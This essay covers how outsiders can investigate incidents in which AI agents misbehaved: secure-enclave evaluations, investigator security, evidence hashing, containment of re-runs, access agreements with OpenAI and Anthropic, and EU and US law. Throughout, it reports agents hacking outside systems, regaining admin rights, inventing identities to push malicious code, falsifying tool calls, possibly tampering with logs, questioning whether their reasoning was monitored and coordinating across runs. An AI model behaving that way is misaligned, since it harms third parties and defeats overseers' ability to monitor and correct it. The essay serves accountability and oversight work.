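In 2024, OpenMined tested secure enclaves with Anthropic and the UK's AISI (then the AI Safety Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the test used GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's private models and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential data. With everyone on one call, the evaluation took 28 minutes. The transfer and computing took 71 seconds of that, and writing and approving the code took the rest.

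That ratio would be awkward for an investigator who wants to test twenty edits, because twenty approvals at 27 minutes each would take nine hours of meetings. The parties could instead approve one program that accepts any edited transcript and returns only a count. Errors would still be hard to diagnose. If the agent's database failed to load, for example, nobody could log in to the sealed machine to find out why.

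Neither side risked real secrets in the 2024 pilot, so it did not show whether two organisations would trust an enclave with them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* presents the 2026 pilot as the first in which they did. Google DeepMind loaded Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into an enclave with a single H100. The research institute AVERI then tested the model on unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it on its own prompts.

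*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), the public announcement, states that Google could not see the test prompts. The technical report qualifies this claim. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect some of Google's code, which was too hard to replace with open-source parts. Outsiders could not reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, and Google also owned the model and ran the cloud. Keeping the prompts secret from Google therefore still depended partly on Google. That may be tolerable for a benchmark, but after an incident the developer has a stake in the result, so the investigator should ask for another company's cloud or at least an independent verifier.

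The 2026 pilot was also limited to sending prompts and collecting answers. Restarting an agent with tools and a database inside an enclave would be a larger job. In the United States, NIST's *Announcement* of a research agreement between its Center for AI Standards and Innovation and OpenMined covers private evaluation methods in general.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, but they took that figure from a 2023 Nvidia article and did not measure it. Others have measured the slowdown, including Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, and Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai:

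| Measurement | What ran | Enclave hardware | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits | Ordinary processor in Amazon's cloud | 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU |
| Schambach and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | One H200 GPU | 35% to 74% more time between tokens |
| Asad and Grunseid | Language-model inference | B200 GPUs | 1% to 3% less throughput when well configured; 30% to 40% less with standard software |

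At the speed Schnabl and colleagues measured, generating fifty continuations of 2,000 tokens each would take 15 hours and cost $5.80 in the enclave, compared with about eight minutes and 12 cents on the ordinary GPU. The enclave is therefore about 48 times as expensive. (The figure of 21.7 in the paper's introduction matches its prices for a processor running without an enclave.) On the H200, an hour's work would take about 80 to 105 minutes, which hardly matters to an investigator.

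Much of the GPU overhead comes from encrypting traffic between the processor and the GPU, so it usually shrinks when the GPU handles many requests at once, such as fifty continuations run in parallel. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable gap in throughput between running inside and outside the enclave, although the larger of its two models could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests inside.

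Model size is the bigger obstacle. Enclaves can handle models with billions of parameters, which Tlaie and Farrell described as an open question in March 2025. But the largest models run on many GPUs at once, and Trask and colleagues describe sealed clusters as the next milestone. The 2024 pilot's report warns that the timing of messages between the GPUs in such a cluster could leak information about the model.

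### Investigators as targets

Attackers can get in through an outside investigator with privileged access as well as through the developer. METR sorts its data into four categories, from published results to highly sensitive information. The most sensitive category includes developers' training processes and internal incidents, so the findings of an incident investigation would belong there. The second most sensitive covers the outputs of private models, hidden chains of thought, and keys to models that run without production safeguards.

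In August 2026, METR described two attacks on its systems. One, the theft of API credits in March, began with a researcher's application that was supposed to require a login. A flaw silently disabled the login and left the application open to the internet for several days. The researcher had no access to the two sensitive categories, which limited the damage to public models.

In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to reach frontier models. They tried stolen passwords, sent deceptive messages to staff, and used AI agents to search METR's public services for weaknesses. METR shut down nearly all of those services and cut off internal access to sensitive data. A few days later, it restored its public transcript viewer without noticing a bug that could expose unpublished results. The viewer's database should have contained only ordinary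 data, but someone had accidentally included some output from sensitive models. An outside security researcher found and reported the bug.

METR and its security consultants believe that nobody accessed sensitive information in either attack. The hackers had probed the faulty service in passing, but the records contain no sign that they discovered the bug. Although METR is assessing its own systems, its willingness to disclose unflattering details makes the assessment credible. METR's separation of sensitive from ordinary data failed in May because of a filing error, which vetting would not have prevented. Investigators would have less data to misfile if they left transcripts on the developer's machines and took home only cleared notes.

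An access key to a model without safeguards needs the tightest limits. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use such a model to help with a cyberattack, and so could someone who stole the key. An investigation usually needs the model without safeguards only for reading transcripts full of hacking, while re-runs should start with the safeguards that were in place during the incident. The developer can therefore issue a separate key for each use and restrict the one without safeguards to a supervised computer.

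Both keys should expire when the visit ends and have a spending limit. METR's stolen key had no limit. An investigator who plans 200 short continuations can estimate the tokens in advance, so a sensible limit is easy to set. METR has since added spending alerts where it could, shortened the life of its credentials and separated its public services from its internal ones.

### Altered evidence

The developer has an obvious motive to change the record of an incident, and an intruder may want to hide a break-in. The agent may also have been able to change the record. At OpenAI, agents regained administrator rights over their message board's server a day before the company copied it.

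The easiest control is to hash every transcript, checkpoint and database snapshot on the first day and give the digests to everyone involved. A large file's digest reveals practically nothing about its contents, so the investigator can keep the digest even when the file has to stay on site. All re-runs then use copies. Tlaie and Farrell also want a permanent log of who accessed what and which computations ran, which they argue would be crucial for tracing an incident's causes. They suggest storing the log on a blockchain, but this adds little if three parties with different interests each keep the digests.

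Enclaves can also protect the results. In the protocol by Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave signs a statement that links the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the data, and publishes it in a public log. In the deletion case, nobody could later claim that the 38 deletions came from a different version of the model. The parties can repeat the test on enclaves from different manufacturers, so that a reader who distrusts one can rely on another. This weakens secrecy, because each additional enclave holds the weights and the data, and a breach of any one would expose them.

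None of this reveals changes that the developer or the agent made before the first hash.

### Re-runs that reach the outside world

A re-run is more likely than an ordinary test to provoke dangerous behaviour, because it starts from a model and a transcript that have already produced it and repeats them many times. If the deletion agent deletes live records in 18% of continuations, 200 re-runs will produce about 36 deletion attempts, and the investigator has to be sure that each one affects only a copy of the records.

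Outside testers can get containment wrong just as developers can. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of seven models, carried out to compare two simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see what the models could do. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

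AISI had given the agents the access they used, so they didn't break out of anything. AISI had accepted the risk of this access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The behaviour began on 25 July, and general security software flagged unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

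This has also happened to testers other than AISI. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes Meta's explanation that Irregular, an independent testing company, had accidentally given the model internet access. Anthropic also traced its own incidents to misconfigured tests.

Isolating re-runs from the live internet protects the investigator's results as well as the public. In the AISI incident, an agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Resetting the test machine between runs would not have removed those messages. If fifty re-runs share the live internet, the first can influence the other forty-nine, and the investigator can no longer treat them as independent.

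For the deletion agent, containment could look like this:

1. *Isolate the network.* The replica has no connection to the internet or to the company's live systems, and the name db-main-2 leads to the copy. Before loading the model, an engineer confirms from inside the replica that outside connections fail.
2. *Imitate what is missing.* Recorded or mock replies replace the ticket system, with the risks to realism that any imitation brings.
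3. *Make the old credentials worthless.* The transcript may contain the password that the agent used that night. The company cancels it on the live system but lets the replica accept it, so that the investigator doesn't need to edit the transcript. Any new credentials expire at the end of the session.
4. *Watch the runs live.* Software blocks and reports any attempt to reach an address outside the replica. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block such actions as they happen.
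5. *Agree on how to stop.* A named person on each shift can end everything without asking permission, and certain events, such as the loss of the monitor, end it automatically. The procedure pauses the agents, cuts the network, saves their state as evidence and cancels the credentials. Nobody restarts the runs until someone has explained what happened.

The team should rehearse the last step with a harmless agent. Models that read the transcripts need similar restrictions, because they will also read the planted comment that may have misled the deletion agent.

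Some of AISI's lessons conflict with the purpose of a re-run. AISI now checks that each task can be solved in the intended way, because impossible tasks seem to push models towards breaking rules. But an investigator may have to leave a task impossible, because its impossibility may have caused the incident. A model that originally had access to the open internet will behave most naturally with that access restored, but hardly any question about a past incident justifies the risk.

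Enclaves also make live monitoring harder, because they hide the run from the people who would watch it. The monitor would have to run inside the enclave and send out only alarms. In the design by Trask and colleagues, the party that hosts the enclave can switch it off. They speculate that an enclave would also halt by itself if a model altered its own test software, because the hash would no longer match. But the hash check might miss the change. By their description, the enclave measures each layer of software as it loads, and they warn that an administrator with access could change the code after the enclave had issued its signed hash. A capable agent might be able to do the same.

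### Does security justify refusing access?

Developers can reasonably object that every additional person with access is another possible source of leaks. Casper and colleagues reply that the weights need not leave the developer's servers, and that suitable controls can make the risk comparable to that of existing practices, such as giving employees access. Investigators would still add to the existing risk. If 1,000 employees can already access a model and three investigators receive the same access under the same rules, the number of people who could leak it rises by 0.3%. Investigators may be easier to attack than employees if they work from their own offices, as METR's experience suggests, but the difference is much smaller if they use the developer's building and computers.

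The reply is most convincing about theft of weights. It doesn't cover the exposure of customers' data or the loss of training secrets, which people can memorise. It also doesn't cover the danger of the re-run itself, although a developer faces that danger anyway if its own staff repeat the incident.

Charnock and colleagues argue that the benefits of deeper access might outweigh these risks, since companies often agree to outside assessments that the law doesn't require. This is weak evidence, because most of those assessments involved much shallower access. Companies may have agreed to them because they had little to lose.

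A developer has the strongest case for refusing access when nobody can yet run the model safely, as when OpenAI locked away the main model in the Hugging Face attack. This justifies a delay until a sealed replica is ready, but not withholding transcripts, which can't carry out an attack. OpenAI did hand over the transcripts. A developer that rejects a request on security grounds should have to name the threat, because doing so often identifies a narrower form of access it could grant. For example, if the developer is worried about leaking activations, it can still give the investigator a count of deletions.

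## Agreements on scope, access and publication

Before the investigator of the deleted records loads a model or opens a transcript, they and the provider have to agree on terms. The provider knows far more about which records exist, so it has an advantage in the negotiation. These invented clauses would suit the deletion case:

| Term | Possible clause |
|---|---|
| Questions | Why the agent deleted live records, and whether the model has done similar things for other customers |
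| Dates | From the agent's first day at the company to the end of the investigation |
| Models | The version that ran that night, with restarts from any step, and the current version for comparison |
| Data | Transcripts, tickets, scaffold code and change logs; the provider gives written reasons for refusing anything else |
| Staff | The engineers who ran the model and its logging, free to discuss confidential matters |
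| Duration | Two weeks, counted from the day the data arrive |
| Payment | No fee; the provider covers computing costs up to a fixed sum |
| Corrections | The provider has ten days to point out factual errors; the investigator decides what to change |
| Redaction | Customers' data, passwords and trade secrets from an agreed list; the report marks every cut |
| Publication | 30 days after the provider receives the draft, whether or not it likes the result |

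The terms of the agreement depend on one another. Permission to run the model for two weeks is of little use if the provider takes 12 days to restore the database, so the two weeks here start when the data arrive. The period the agreement covers matters as much as the questions it covers. If the agent had nearly wiped another database a month earlier, but the agreement covered only the night of the deletion, the investigator could mistake a recurring problem for an isolated one.

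### Seven questions at OpenAI

In July 2026, Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to answer these questions about the attack on Hugging Face:

1. Which models took part, did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing, and were any of them not intended for production?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
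5. Did they take active steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did different copies of the models collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of the ExploitGym benchmark contribute to the behaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones that METR had published the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which concerns the test. The request was reasonable, because the ExploitGym paper estimates that agents can't exploit 30% to 40% of the benchmark's target programs in the intended way. But the seventh is also the only question about a cause outside the agents' instructions, reasoning and dealings with one another. The agreement did not cover how OpenAI's training had produced the behaviour.

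It also left out two other topics from METR's list: whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope, as was whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face.

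Investigators can answer the seven permitted questions from transcripts, though imperfectly, but most of the excluded questions about the agents' behaviour require the model or its training records. The scope therefore made the absence of HPIM, the locked-away research model, seem a smaller gap than it was.

OpenAI also set the dates the inquiry covered, 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator rights on the package server then, but the investigators couldn't check this under the agreement. The end date has better support. OpenAI said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened on 13 July, and both Hugging Face's account and the transcripts suggest that the agents lost access then. Stopping there is sensible for an inquiry into one attack, but the period is too narrow for an inquiry into how these models behave, because they had been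 setting up unauthorised message boards since May and compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

METR could address wider questions elsewhere. Its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September. According to METR's summary, the testimony covers the Hugging Face incident, patterns in agent risks across the industry, and better ways to anticipate future incidents. An agreement can limit what investigators examine without limiting what their organisation says from other evidence. The parties should settle this in writing, including whether investigators can brief legislators and regulators.

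### Thirty excerpts and a redaction statement

OpenAI agreed from the outset that Wijk and colleagues could describe the general scope and terms of their work, which is why outsiders can debate them. It could remove any other non-public information from the report.

OpenAI and the investigators tried to agree on wording to describe each important cut. A statement at the front of the report covers anything they couldn't agree on. It says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes otherwise. Readers have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important, but they can learn whether a cut mattered without seeing the removed material.

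The cuts the report does note include some figures about the transcripts, part of an agent's name, and context on how OpenAI had trained and used HPIM. The missing context is the most serious loss because HPIM's training is a suspected cause of the incident.

OpenAI also let the investigators quote only thirty excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning in their public report, although their private report contained more than 100. They paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets. Paraphrasing loses important evidence when the dispute is about motive. For example, one of the thirty excerpts includes the words "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" To paraphrase this, the investigators would have had to decide whether the agent was asking, assuming or hoping. OpenAI cited intellectual property as the reason for the limit. A hundred short passages would hardly help anyone train an imitation,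 so OpenAI was presumably concerned about what the wording might reveal about its methods.

OpenAI's comments on the draft went beyond errors and secrets, and in response the investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Such changes can matter even when every sentence stays true. If the report on the deleted records moved "the agent had recognised the database as live" from the summary to page 30, far fewer people would read that finding. Some scientific journals publish referees' comments and the authors' replies alongside a paper. An investigator could do the same with the developer's comments, leaving out any secrets.

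OpenAI reviewed the outside investigators' report, but the investigators didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication, even though it drew partly on their work. Checking its claims was also out of scope for them. If the two sides had exchanged drafts, somebody might have noticed that the reports seem to conflict on whether agents tampered with the real logs.

### Eight weeks at Anthropic

In September, Anthropic announced a signed agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems. The initial term is eight weeks, compared with the two days OpenAI first offered. Both sides must agree to any extension, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees are allowed to share confidential information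 with it.

With the wider set of transcripts, METR can investigate whether the incidents belong to a pattern, which it couldn't do at OpenAI. Anthropic's own search found nothing else as severe as the four known incidents. It scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. METR could check this result by planting a few known cases among the transcripts and repeating part of the search, if the agreement gives it enough transcripts.

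Preparing material for outsiders had already helped Anthropic find another incident. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of runs with internet access. Staff found these runs in August while assembling material for METR, and discovered the fourth incident in them.

Anthropic also published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so readers can use it to check Anthropic's interpretation. For the OpenAI incident, readers have thirty excerpts. This is partly because one agent's run is much easier to clear for publication than 1,300 transcripts from a largely unreleased model.

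It is unclear whether METR can run the models. When Anthropic announced the agreement, it mentioned "wide-ranging access" and named transcripts and employees, but did not mention sampling from the models or restarting the runs. Outsiders can run the internal research model and the early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 only if Anthropic gives them access, because neither is on sale. Anthropic's experiments depended on restarting runs, so METR would need to be able to do the same to check those experiments properly.

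METR doesn't appear to have published its findings yet. Its list of updates includes no report on these incidents up to 5 November, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the OpenAI report.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Both companies have since announced arrangements that don't begin with a particular incident. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. The report adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

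The arrangement covers incidents as well as Anthropic's general risks and practices, so METR wouldn't need to negotiate from scratch after the next incident. Anthropic can't veto publication. It can require cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified. Tools like those Anthropic's own risk assessors use ought to let METR run at least some models. It is less certain that they include the old model version involved in an incident, with its original environment.

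OpenAI followed in November with its first phase of embedded assessments. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's plan for METR to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). METR would choose its own priorities within that run, sample from relevant checkpoints, and see the training and test records.

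This is the closest of the announced arrangements to re-simulation. With a saved checkpoint and a transcript from the same training run, METR could in principle restart the model just before it misbehaved and count how often it did so again. But the plan covers one training run and gives METR no general right to re-run future incidents, and OpenAI's wording, "intend to conduct", leaves room for change.

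The terms for the other assessors are also more detailed than those of the July agreement. Mowshowitz quotes a rule under which Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The rule helps prevent Apollo from publishing an employee's mistaken offhand remark. Under the same rule, one of the more useful remarks in the August report, the researcher's comment about training agents to collaborate, would also have needed OpenAI's attestation, because the investigators couldn't test it.

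Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for its embedded staff, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If they disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report, so at least one body with some authority over the company will have the evidence that the public doesn't get. Appeals need a deadline, though, because they could otherwise outlast a six-week pilot.

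| Arrangement (2026) | Stage | Incidents | Running the models | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August | Completed | One attack | Not the main model | OpenAI could redact anything non-public |
| METR on Anthropic's incidents, September | Agreed; apparently no report yet | Four | Unclear | Unclear |
| METR inside Anthropic, October | Under way | Included | Likely for some models; unclear for those from incidents | No veto; redaction in narrow categories |
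| Four assessors at OpenAI, November | Starting | No particular incident | Selected models and checkpoints | OpenAI can seek redactions; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Mowshowitz welcomes the OpenAI pilots because they are voluntary, even though they fall short of Altman's promise. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo Research's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, which might prevent Apollo from determining whether the models can act against users. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain such limits publicly, which it regards as essential to the deal.

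### Redaction rights in use

Developers don't necessarily cut as much from a review as their agreements allow. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed only minor wording and improved some methodology in response to its comments.

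Two weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out without most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which Anthropic cut to avoid helping other developers catch up. METR could still freely state its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic's right to redact "any non-public information" from this assessment is much broader than the narrow categories it had announced in October, most likely because the assessment had its own terms.

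The outcomes differed because the first review relied entirely on a report that Anthropic had already written, while the second dealt with the pace of the company's research, which is itself a trade secret. Incident reports will probably fall between the two. A provider has little reason to hide how often the deletion agent deleted records with and without the planted comment, but much more reason to hide a training method that made the agent careless. Its redactions are therefore likely to be heaviest for the causes that affect other customers.

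Other arrangements give the company control at an earlier stage. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote private reports for the participating companies, which then approved what non-public information it could disclose. Under that procedure, a detail stays secret unless the company clears it, whereas a right of redaction allows publication unless the company objects. In November, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 that Anthropic had been able to review and edit before METR approved the text. An investigator would do better with the right to publish a separate text, as METR had at OpenAI.

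In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators at OpenAI, gives the personal view that readers need the evidence as well as the verdict. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an evaluator can't simply certify that a company has passed. Incident reports need evidence too. If two competent investigators could read the same transcript and disagree about whether the agent knew the database was live, a one-line finding without the transcript is of limited use.

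### The dispute over independence

Critics such as the forecaster Peter Wildeford say OpenAI's terms ruled out an independent investigation. Much supports this view. OpenAI set the dates, agreed to a short list of questions, selected the first transcripts and could make cuts to the report. It could also decide whether to invite the same people back after the next incident.

Payment is a smaller problem. METR took no fee, and the free API credits were worth under 1% of the roughly $71 million in funding commitments that METR announced in August for the preceding six months. However, its work depends on access that only the companies can grant.

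Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that they worried about discouraging developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this worry affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive claims. They also consider it very valuable for independent researchers to arrive while the company is still investigating, and they call the exercise an excellent precedent.

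Any bias therefore probably made the report gentler on OpenAI, but readers can't tell which passages it affected. It is unlikely to have changed the count of agents on the message board. It could more easily have affected which findings led the summary or how hard the investigators contested a redaction. However, the published report includes the falsified tool calls and a long account of what the investigators couldn't examine, neither of which flatters OpenAI. The company also let the investigators return twice after they pointed out gaps in the data.

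Wildeford's criticism is right about the scope but less persuasive as a reason to dismiss the findings. The investigators did not independently choose what they could analyse, but their analysis was reasonably independent because they chose their own methods and checked whether OpenAI's data was complete.

The same difficulty is growing at Anthropic, which says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR tests Anthropic's models before release, reviews its risk reports, has a team inside the company and is investigating its incidents. A harsh incident report could put all this work at risk, even if METR takes no fees.

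Goodfire's position at OpenAI is more awkward because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz remarks that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's protocols do include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

Developers could reduce this dependence by signing the terms before an incident. They wouldn't yet know which dates or questions might embarrass them, and investigators wouldn't have to negotiate access while logs were expiring. A developer could also agree to a pool of qualified organisations and let someone else choose among them each time, so that an investigator's next job wouldn't depend on pleasing the last host. METR's place inside Anthropic partly achieves the first aim but not the second. Both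 arrangements would still need the developer's consent unless a law required them.

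## Laws that require or permit access

Some laws can require a provider to cooperate with an investigator even if it rejects every clause the investigator proposes. These laws impose four duties that are easy to confuse. In the deletion case, the provider might have to report the incident to an authority, preserve the transcript and the model version, hand over documents, or let somebody run the agent again from step 30. A provider could report the incident on time and send the regulator a complete transcript, but then delete the weights needed to run the agent again.

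The EU's AI Act imposes all four duties in some form, while the state laws in California and New York mainly require reports. The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems companies build with them. Its strictest rules for systems apply to "high-risk" ones, which either serve a sensitive purpose listed in the Act, such as sorting job applicants, or are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

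| Rule | Who has to comply | From | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed purposes; 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Preserve automatic logs for at least six months |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 on paper, later in practice | Report; don't alter the system before telling the authorities |
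| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later | Report; under the Code, keep documentation for five years |
| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Providers of general-purpose models | Enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Hand over documents; let the Commission run the model |
| AI Act, Article 75a | Mainly companies that build a system on their own model | August 2026 | On order, preserve data, hand over documents and give access to the system |
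| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 1 January 2026 | Report |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 1 January 2027 | Report |

### Logs and incident reports in the EU

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's edition of the EU AI Act, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

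The logs required by Article 12 of the EU AI Act could be inadequate for a re-run. The article requires logging of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but sets a specific minimum only for remote biometric identification: the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified it. It doesn't mention prompts, written reasoning, random seeds or the model version, so a provider could comply and still be unable to restart its agent partway through a run.

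These rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to the dates in the table. Most systems on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly.

Article 73 covers serious incidents. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, a provider normally has 15 days to report an incident, 10 if somebody has died, and 2 if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate without delay and cooperate with the authorities. The Omnibus left the article's start date at 2 August 2026. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't take effect until December 2027, so it probably binds nobody yet.

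One sentence in Article 73 comes close to requiring providers to preserve evidence. A provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Once the provider has informed them, this sentence no longer prevents such an investigation, and a routine update or the scheduled retirement of a model is not obviously an "investigation". Restarting a copy of the agent shouldn't count as altering the system, so the provider could do that straight away.

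The deletion agent would probably fall outside all three articles anyway, because cleaning up a company's databases is not ordinarily one of the listed purposes, even if the agent does serious damage.

The duties for general-purpose models are more likely to apply. Article 55 requires providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to track and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives them one way to comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. It allows two days for an initial report on an incident affecting critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The provider must then update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60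 days after that.

The five-day limit probably applied to the attack on Hugging Face, because some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, so an initial report would have been due around 25 July.

The Code also requires a root cause analysis that covers the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs, and any safeguards that failed. Ezell and colleagues objected to a draft because the EU hadn't explained how to conduct one. The final version specifies more of what the analysis must contain but still not how to do it, so a provider could write it entirely from the transcript. An incident also counts as resolved once the provider has adopted corrective measures, even if nobody knows why it happened. The five-year retention rule applies to documentation of the information gathered, which need not include the weights or a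 working copy of the environment.

### The Commission's power to run a model

The European Commission's *Article 92* sets out the strongest power in any of these laws. It lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, evaluate a model through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". In the deletion case, an evaluation could proceed like this:

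1. The AI Office requests documents from the provider under Article 91. If they are insufficient to assess compliance, it can move on to an evaluation. It can also open one to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists, for which EUR-Lex gives a threshold of at least a simple majority.
2. It consults the board of member states' representatives, and may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about internal tests and safeguards.
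3. The Commission issues a decision that names the technical means of access, the parts of the model it covers, and a deadline.
4. It may appoint independent experts. The provider can object to them in writing but can't choose them.
5. The provider grants access or risks a fine.

Deleting one company's records would hardly be a systemic risk, but a model that knowingly deletes any customer's live data might be one. Investigators might need to re-run the incident to find out whether the model behaves this way. Article 92 refers to investigating systemic risks, which suggests that the AI Office does not have to prove that one exists before it investigates.

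Before this year it was unclear how much access the rules would allow. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, complained in its response to the draft rules that outside evaluators typically get only black-box access. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, addresses much of that complaint. Access may include the weights, source code, hosting infrastructure and everything the provider's employees can reach. It may also include the ability to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction", which seems broad enough to cover restarts, edited transcripts, prefilled reasoning and changes to activations.

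Two provisions would have helped METR and Redwood Research. The Commission can set minimum levels for speed and throughput, so a provider couldn't grant investigators access to the model and then severely limit their rate of requests. It can also order the provider to disable logging of the Commission's access where confidentiality requires it. The provider then couldn't infer the investigators' hypotheses from their queries, but the Commission would have to keep its own record of every run so that others could check the results.

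The regulation doesn't require providers to keep old versions of their models, and the Commission can't run a version that has been deleted. The regulation also covers only the provider's model, not the affected company's database or ticket system. It is also unclear whether Article 92 applies to a research model like HPIM that was never on the market.

Article 75a, which the Omnibus added, fills part of the gap. It applies mainly where the same company supplies both the model and the system, as when a provider sells its own coding agent. The AI Office can order such a company to give access to the system, explain it, and retain all data and documents needed to assess compliance. The Office can also enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. The leading American developers may have the relevant engineers and servers outside the EU, in which case the Office would depend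 on remote access. An order to retain "data and documents" might also cover a model's weights, but this isn't explicit in the text.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days after discovering the incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They have to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. They don't have to analyse the cause or let anyone examine the model.

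The definition covers only certain incidents that cause death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The deleted records wouldn't qualify. The Hugging Face attack could qualify only under the deception clause, which excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. That exclusion may not apply, because ExploitGym was designed to test hacking rather than deception, but OpenAI could still dispute that catastrophic risk materially increased.

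New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither state's law gives outside investigators a right to run the model.

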